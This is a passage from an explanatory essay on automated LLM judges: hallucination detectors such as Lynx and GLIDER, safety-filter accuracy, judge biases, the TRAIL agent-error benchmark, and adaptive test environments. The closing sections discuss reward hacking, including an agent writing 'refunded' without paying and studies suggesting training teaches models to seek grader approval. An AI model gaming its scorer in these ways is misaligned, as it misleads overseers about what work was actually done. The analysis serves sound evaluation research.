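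Lynx's advertised 2.2-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also difficult to interpret. Claude's CovidQA score is 88.2 percent in the guide but 70.8 percent in the earlier model card. Claude's overall score in the model card is 83.7 percent, but its six task scores there average 76.4 percent.

Lynx could only check answers against documents. *GLIDER* (Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues, 2024), with Qian again as last author, describes a more general judge. The user writes a criterion, such as "is the tone polite?", and says what each score means. GLIDER returns its reasoning, the words in the text that most influenced it, and a score on a scale of 0–1, 1–3 or 1–5. It has 3.8 billion parameters and is built on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Deshpande and colleagues wanted a judge that was cheap enough to run as a guardrail and usable by institutions that can't send customer data to an outside company.

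Most of the training data was again synthetic. Llama 3.1 70B generated texts covering 183 criteria and 685 subject areas, with a correct and an incorrect verdict for each. The same model then checked the examples, and the researchers removed 18,258 of them, almost 15 percent, for faults such as duplication. GLIDER was first trained to imitate good verdicts, and then trained on the pairs to raise the probability of the correct verdict and lower that of the incorrect one.

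GLIDER's headline result was a higher correlation with human ratings than GPT-4o on a test called FLASK, 0.615 against 0.610, but the reported margin of 0.01 makes that a tie. (A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Averaged over all the rating tests, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, 0.548 to 0.534, and it was well ahead at choosing the better of two answers, with an average score of 0.843 against 0.776. GLIDER's results are impressive for such a small model, since untrained Phi-3.5-mini scored only 0.328 on the ratings.

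Deshpande and colleagues also report that three expert annotators agreed with about 91 percent of GLIDER's scores on 100 samples. This figure can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6, because it comes from an easier test. A person who sees a verdict with a plausible explanation may accept a score that they wouldn't have given themselves.

GLIDER also applied criteria very literally. When asked whether a text contained misinformation, it flagged a Turkish question about whether doctors give a medicine to children under 11, on the grounds that the age limit lacked evidence. A question makes no claim, but the criterion didn't specify how to handle questions. Deshpande and colleagues advise users to run a simple version of the criterion, study the failures and add detail, which again requires a person to read outputs.

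### Filters for unsafe answers

Qian had already helped test how well automatic judges detect unsafe responses. For *SimpleSafetyTests*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 prompts that almost any chatbot should refuse, on subjects such as suicide, fraud and child abuse. They gave the prompts to 15 models, with and without an instruction to be safe, and three trained annotators labelled all 3,000 responses. The annotators agreed unanimously on 92 percent and judged 608 unsafe.

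The researchers then ran five automatic filters on the same responses. Here are four of them:

| Filter | Overall accuracy | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a new prompt | 89% | 95% | 88% |
| Perspective API (Jigsaw) | 72% | 18% | 86% |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 70% | 29% | 81% |
| Mistral's moderation prompt | 45% | 75% | 38% |

A filter that labeled every response safe would have scored 79.7 percent, better than all but GPT-4. Vidgen and colleagues concluded that the Perspective and OpenAI tools were unsuitable for this test despite their reasonable overall scores, partly because the tools' categories didn't fit. OpenAI's tool had no category for scams and caught 4 percent of the unsafe responses about them. But it had a category for violence and still caught none of the unsafe responses about physical harm. The fifth filter, Meta's LlamaGuard,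 caught 1 percent of the unsafe responses about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

The best filter was GPT-4, a general-purpose model given written instructions, but about a third of its flags were false alarms. Patronus AI later described this kind of judge as unreliable when it was selling Lynx. All 100 prompts were dangerous, so the test didn't measure how often the filter would interrupt a harmless conversation.

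## Whether the judge itself can be trusted

Using one language model to check another can look circular, because the second may be as unreliable as the first and may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. The objection is strongest when a model checks its own work. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, includes a method in which a model states how confident it is in its answer. With this method, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged an AUROC of 59.5 percent over 17 data sets. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 50 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored exactly 50 percent, no better than guessing.

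A judge like Lynx has an advantage because it can compare the answer with a document. In the skyscraper case, it only has to detect that Albany isn't New York City. But sometimes, as in the field-goal case, checking an answer means repeating the work of producing it.

Liu and colleagues, in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, give some idea of how much this matters. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a judge, with and without a reasoning mode in which it works through the problem before giving a verdict. Their measure was macro-F1. For good and bad answers separately,

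F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and recall is the share of such answers that it identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, so a judge gets little credit for passing everything. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B scored 78.3 on CovidQA but only 56.7 on FinanceBench and 52.3 on DROP, which involve more calculation and counting. With reasoning, it scored 87.6, 83.0 and 76.2. So checking isn't always easy, but a model can get much better at it by taking more time.

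The other reply to the circularity objection is that people can test the judge against human labels. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran such a test on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles, each with summaries by ten language models. The benchmark's creators deliberately chose hard articles, ones on which existing detectors disagreed. The researchers didn't test Lynx, and most of them worked at Vectara, which makes a detector called HHEM.

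The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8 percent, which is the average of the share of bad summaries it caught and the share of good ones it passed. When the researchers also showed it the other nine summaries of the same article, with people's notes on their errors, its balanced accuracy rose to 84.0 percent. It still passed 74 of 396 bad summaries and flagged 27 of 203 good ones.

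Those figures leave out 151 summaries whose labels were less clear-cut. In 84 of them, the worst fault was a detail that was true but missing from the article, like "Manhattan" in the skyscraper example. The judge flagged 34 of these and passed 50, although all 84 fail under the Lynx definition. Tamber and colleagues also found some mistakes in the human labels, so even a perfect judge would have lost a few points.

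The improvement from 68.8 to 84.0 percent came from human annotation of the same articles. Such annotation is practical for comparing models on a fixed set of documents, since people can label the first few models' summaries and the judge can mark the rest. It is much less useful for blocking bad answers in a live product, where each customer may ask about a different document.

A majority vote of three judges was barely more accurate than the best of them alone. With the annotated examples, the three scored 73.2, 77.5 and 79.5 percent, and their vote scored 80.7. If their mistakes were unrelated, and each was equally accurate on good and bad summaries, the vote would have been right about 86 percent of the time. Wrong labels may account for part of the gap, but the gap also suggests that the models tend to fail on the same summaries. A company that checks one model with another should therefore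 measure the judge on that model's own errors.

### Length, order and style

A judge can be fairly accurate overall and still score some answers unfairly. It may give higher scores to longer answers, to the first of two answers it reads, or to answers in its own style. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), on which Qian is last author, acknowledges that LLM judges can propagate biases and cope poorly with long inputs.

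The order problem doesn't arise for Lynx, because it evaluates one answer at a time. A company that uses a judge to choose between two answers can run each pair in both orders and ignore the verdicts that change. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer may really be more complete but also contains more claims that could be wrong.

Tamber and colleagues ran a small check for self-preference by having o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge a range of models, including themselves. None ranked itself first. Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, flagging 31 of its own responses as hallucinated and 29 of o3-mini's. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether any of them judged its own responses more leniently than a human reader would have.

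Even with the annotated examples, o3-mini treated other models unevenly, flagging fewer summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than people had labelled as bad. This kind of error can make a company pick the wrong system. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, o3-mini ranked six in the opposite order from the human labels. Vectara's older leaderboard, which uses HHEM, reversed 16.

A judge's performance also depends on its prompt. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.8 percent on FaithBench with one standard prompt and 66.6 percent with another. Changing the prompt mid-year could therefore look like a change in the product's quality.

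### What rival companies and academics found

In March 2025, Sardana compared five detectors on six data sets. The detectors were Lynx 70B, HHEM, a fine-tuned judge called Prometheus 2, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with written instructions, and Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). TLM adds checks to an ordinary LLM, such as asking the model to reflect on the answer and seeing whether it gives the same answer again. It came first or second on every data set. Cleanlab published the study on its blog and hosts the code, so the result deserves the same caution as Patronus AI's own figures.

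Sardana scored Lynx on only two of the six data sets: FinQA, which has difficult questions about financial reports, and ELI5, which has simplified explanations of complicated subjects. Lynx wasn't among the top two on either. TLM and GPT-4o-mini did best on FinQA, and Prometheus and TLM did best on ELI5, where no detector did very well. The answers in both data sets were real language model responses, without deliberately planted errors. The result therefore fits the earlier worry that Lynx learned to recognise GPT-4o's alterations better than ordinary mistakes.

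Two features of Sardana's study worked against Lynx. The study counted any incorrect response as a hallucination, whereas Lynx is meant to detect answers that the document doesn't support. It also used AUROC, which favors detectors that give graded scores, because a judge that returns only PASS or FAIL can't rank answers that received the same verdict.

The study left Lynx out on the other four data sets on the grounds that Lynx had trained on them. Lynx had trained on CovidQA, PubMedQA and DROP, but not on FinanceBench. Including FinanceBench would have provided a third comparison, though Patronus AI had created that test.

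The comparison that Liu and colleagues published in January 2026 kept RAGTruth, which Sardana had dropped over its labels. They used all six HaluBench tasks and a seventh, SummEval, which consists of summaries. Here are some of the macro-F1 scores:

| Judge | RAGTruth | FinanceBench | DROP | CovidQA | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 73.7 | 40.9 | 46.6 | 57.5 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 66.9 | 90.8 | 75.4 |
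| Lynx 8B, version 1.1 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 64.8 | 97.7 | 77.3 |
| HDM-4B-RL | 68.5 | 84.5 | 74.4 | 92.5 | 79.7 |
| o4-mini | 71.9 | 88.9 | 76.3 | 94.2 | 82.6 |

A judge that passed every answer would get about 45 on RAGTruth, so Lynx does catch some natural hallucinations. Its accuracy alone couldn't show this. But HHEM, which has about one-seventieth as many parameters, did far better on that task, though Tamber and colleagues mention that Vectara trained it partly on RAGTruth data.

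Liu and colleagues' own judge, HDM-4B-RL, is half the size of Lynx and had a higher average score, although Lynx scored higher on three of the seven tasks. Lynx helped to check HDM's training labels, so HDM may have picked up some of its mistakes. o4-mini, a general-purpose model given written instructions, scored highest. By 2026, then, the argument for a small specialised judge rested more on speed, cost and keeping data in-house than on accuracy.

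The performance of other recent detectors also varies widely between data sets. *RAGognizer* (2026) compares a new detector, which marks individual tokens as hallucinated, with existing ones on four sets of questions and answers. One existing detector, LettuceDetect-L, scored 91.9 AUROC on RAGTruth and 60.9 on HDM-Bench. Of the seven detectors in the comparison that need only the text, six scored at least 17 points lower on their worst data set than on their best. A buyer can't tell from a published average how well a judge will do on their own documents.

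Better benchmarks would help, but building them requires the same scarce human labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* finds that no existing benchmark meets all of the paper's criteria. Tests with long documents are especially rare, partly because people find long documents hard to annotate.

### Finding mistakes in an agent's work

An agent's work is longer still. If an agent makes a serious mistake on 1 percent of its steps, the chance that it makes at least one in a 100-step task is

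1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

So the agent would fail 63 percent of the time if errors are independent, each one is fatal, and the agent never repairs any. Real agents notice some of their mistakes. If this one repaired half of them, the failure rate would drop to 39 percent, and if it repaired nine in ten, to about 10 percent. A judge that caught errors as they happened could be very valuable. But false alarms add up in the same way, so a judge that wrongly flagged 1 percent of good steps would interrupt 63 percent of flawless runs.

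Patronus AI's *Introducing TRAIL* gives this compounding of errors as a reason agents are harder to debug than single answers. TRAIL is a benchmark of 148 logs of agents at work. In some, agents built on OpenAI's o3-mini searched for information to answer questions from the GAIA test. In the others, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to fix software bugs from SWE-bench. Deshpande and colleagues placed extra restrictions on the programming agent, such as limits on how much it could print, to encourage errors.

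Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging marked 841 errors and recorded the location and type of each. In one case, the agent wrote that it would call its search assistant, then ran code that only printed the task on the screen. Many errors were less serious. About 42 percent were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions.

The researchers then gave language models the logs and asked them to find the errors. The main score was joint accuracy, which *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes as the share of a model's reported errors that match a human label in both place and type. The best model in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3 percent on the GAIA logs and 5.0 percent on the programming logs. It did better at finding the right place, scoring 54.6 and 23.8 percent. Three of the eight models couldn't process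 the programming logs because these averaged more than 600,000 tokens. Scores tended to fall as logs got longer.

TRAIL provides little evidence about false alarms on whole tasks, because 144 of the 148 logs contain errors. A judge that declared every run faulty would be right 97 percent of the time. Locating the fault is the difficult part, and a developer needs to know the location to fix it.

Later results on TRAIL are mixed. *AgentCompass* (2025) reports that its own tool located errors correctly 65.7 percent of the time on the GAIA logs, a clear improvement on Gemini, but only 25.0 percent of the time on the programming logs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave GPT-4o the name, status and attributes of each step and asked it to pick the step with the labelled error. GPT-4o came within two steps on 18 percent of logs and never chose the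 exact step. With about 32 steps in a log, a random guess would come within two steps roughly 16 percent of the time. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and it was given less information than a full log contains.

Patronus AI's *TRAIL* leaderboard has no entry after May 2025. Two of its three tables list Gemini's scores under Llama 4 Maverick, which had a joint accuracy of zero in the paper. The results are all from older models, so they don't establish how well a current model would do.

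TRAIL also gives some support to Qian's original argument against manual checking. Annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes for each log, so reading 10,000 runs a day would take at least 5,000 hours, and a company could read only a small sample. Automated checking is most needed for agents, but in the TRAIL results it was much less reliable for them than for single answers.

### Tests that change as the agent learns

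In later work, Qian tries to get round this problem by testing agents in simulated environments, where the tester knows the true state of everything. If the task is to refund a customer, a program can check the simulated database to see whether the right person was refunded the right amount. No model has to judge whether the agent's account of its work sounds convincing. The simulated environment is close to the "reference world" that Liu, Gangal and colleagues proposed for defining hallucinations.

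She also argues that fixed tests saturate, meaning models eventually score so high that the test no longer separates them. She proposes generating the tasks, conditions and scoring, and adapting them as the agent learns. In the refund example, a new version might change the refund policy, hide a duplicate order in the customer's account or make the payment system fail halfway through. The scoring would have to change too, because the correct action might now be to refuse the refund.

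Qian says this makes reward hacking harder to sustain. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. Suppose the scoring program checks only that the customer's record contains the word "refunded". An agent could learn to type the word without sending any money. If the next version checks the bank balance, the trick stops working. Her argument is convincing for tricks like this, which depend on a particular flaw.

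The case for automated evaluation is less convincing for an agent that has learned to work out what each scorer rewards. Højmark and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader favored. This evidence comes from one run of one model, but it suggests that training by reward can teach a model to seek the grader's approval.

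*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which van der Weij and colleagues published in December 2026, bears more directly on Qian's proposal. It gives a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning, training that makes behaviour more likely when it scores well. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

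Training on varied tasks would suppress a particular trick, as Qian says, but it would also favour the general habit of looking for whatever the scorer checks. Suppose an agent trains on 10,000 attempts at one task, and typing "refunded" always gets full marks. Training can reinforce that trick up to 10,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks and the trick works on only one, training can reinforce it at most 100 times. But the general habit can benefit the agent on all 100 tasks.

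Honest work and reward-seeking both get full marks in any environment where the scoring is right, so variety doesn't favour reward-seeking by itself. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only when the scoring is wrong, for instance when it gives credit for a refund that never arrived. Qian's proposal therefore depends heavily on the quality of the generated scoring.

Someone has to check that scoring too, and it may be harder to check than a fixed test because it keeps changing. If a company generates 10,000 scoring programs and its staff examine 200 at random and find no faults, up to about 150 of the 10,000 could still be faulty, by the same arithmetic as for sampled answers. An agent that trained on all 10,000 tasks would encounter every faulty program, and could learn from them that cheating raises its score.
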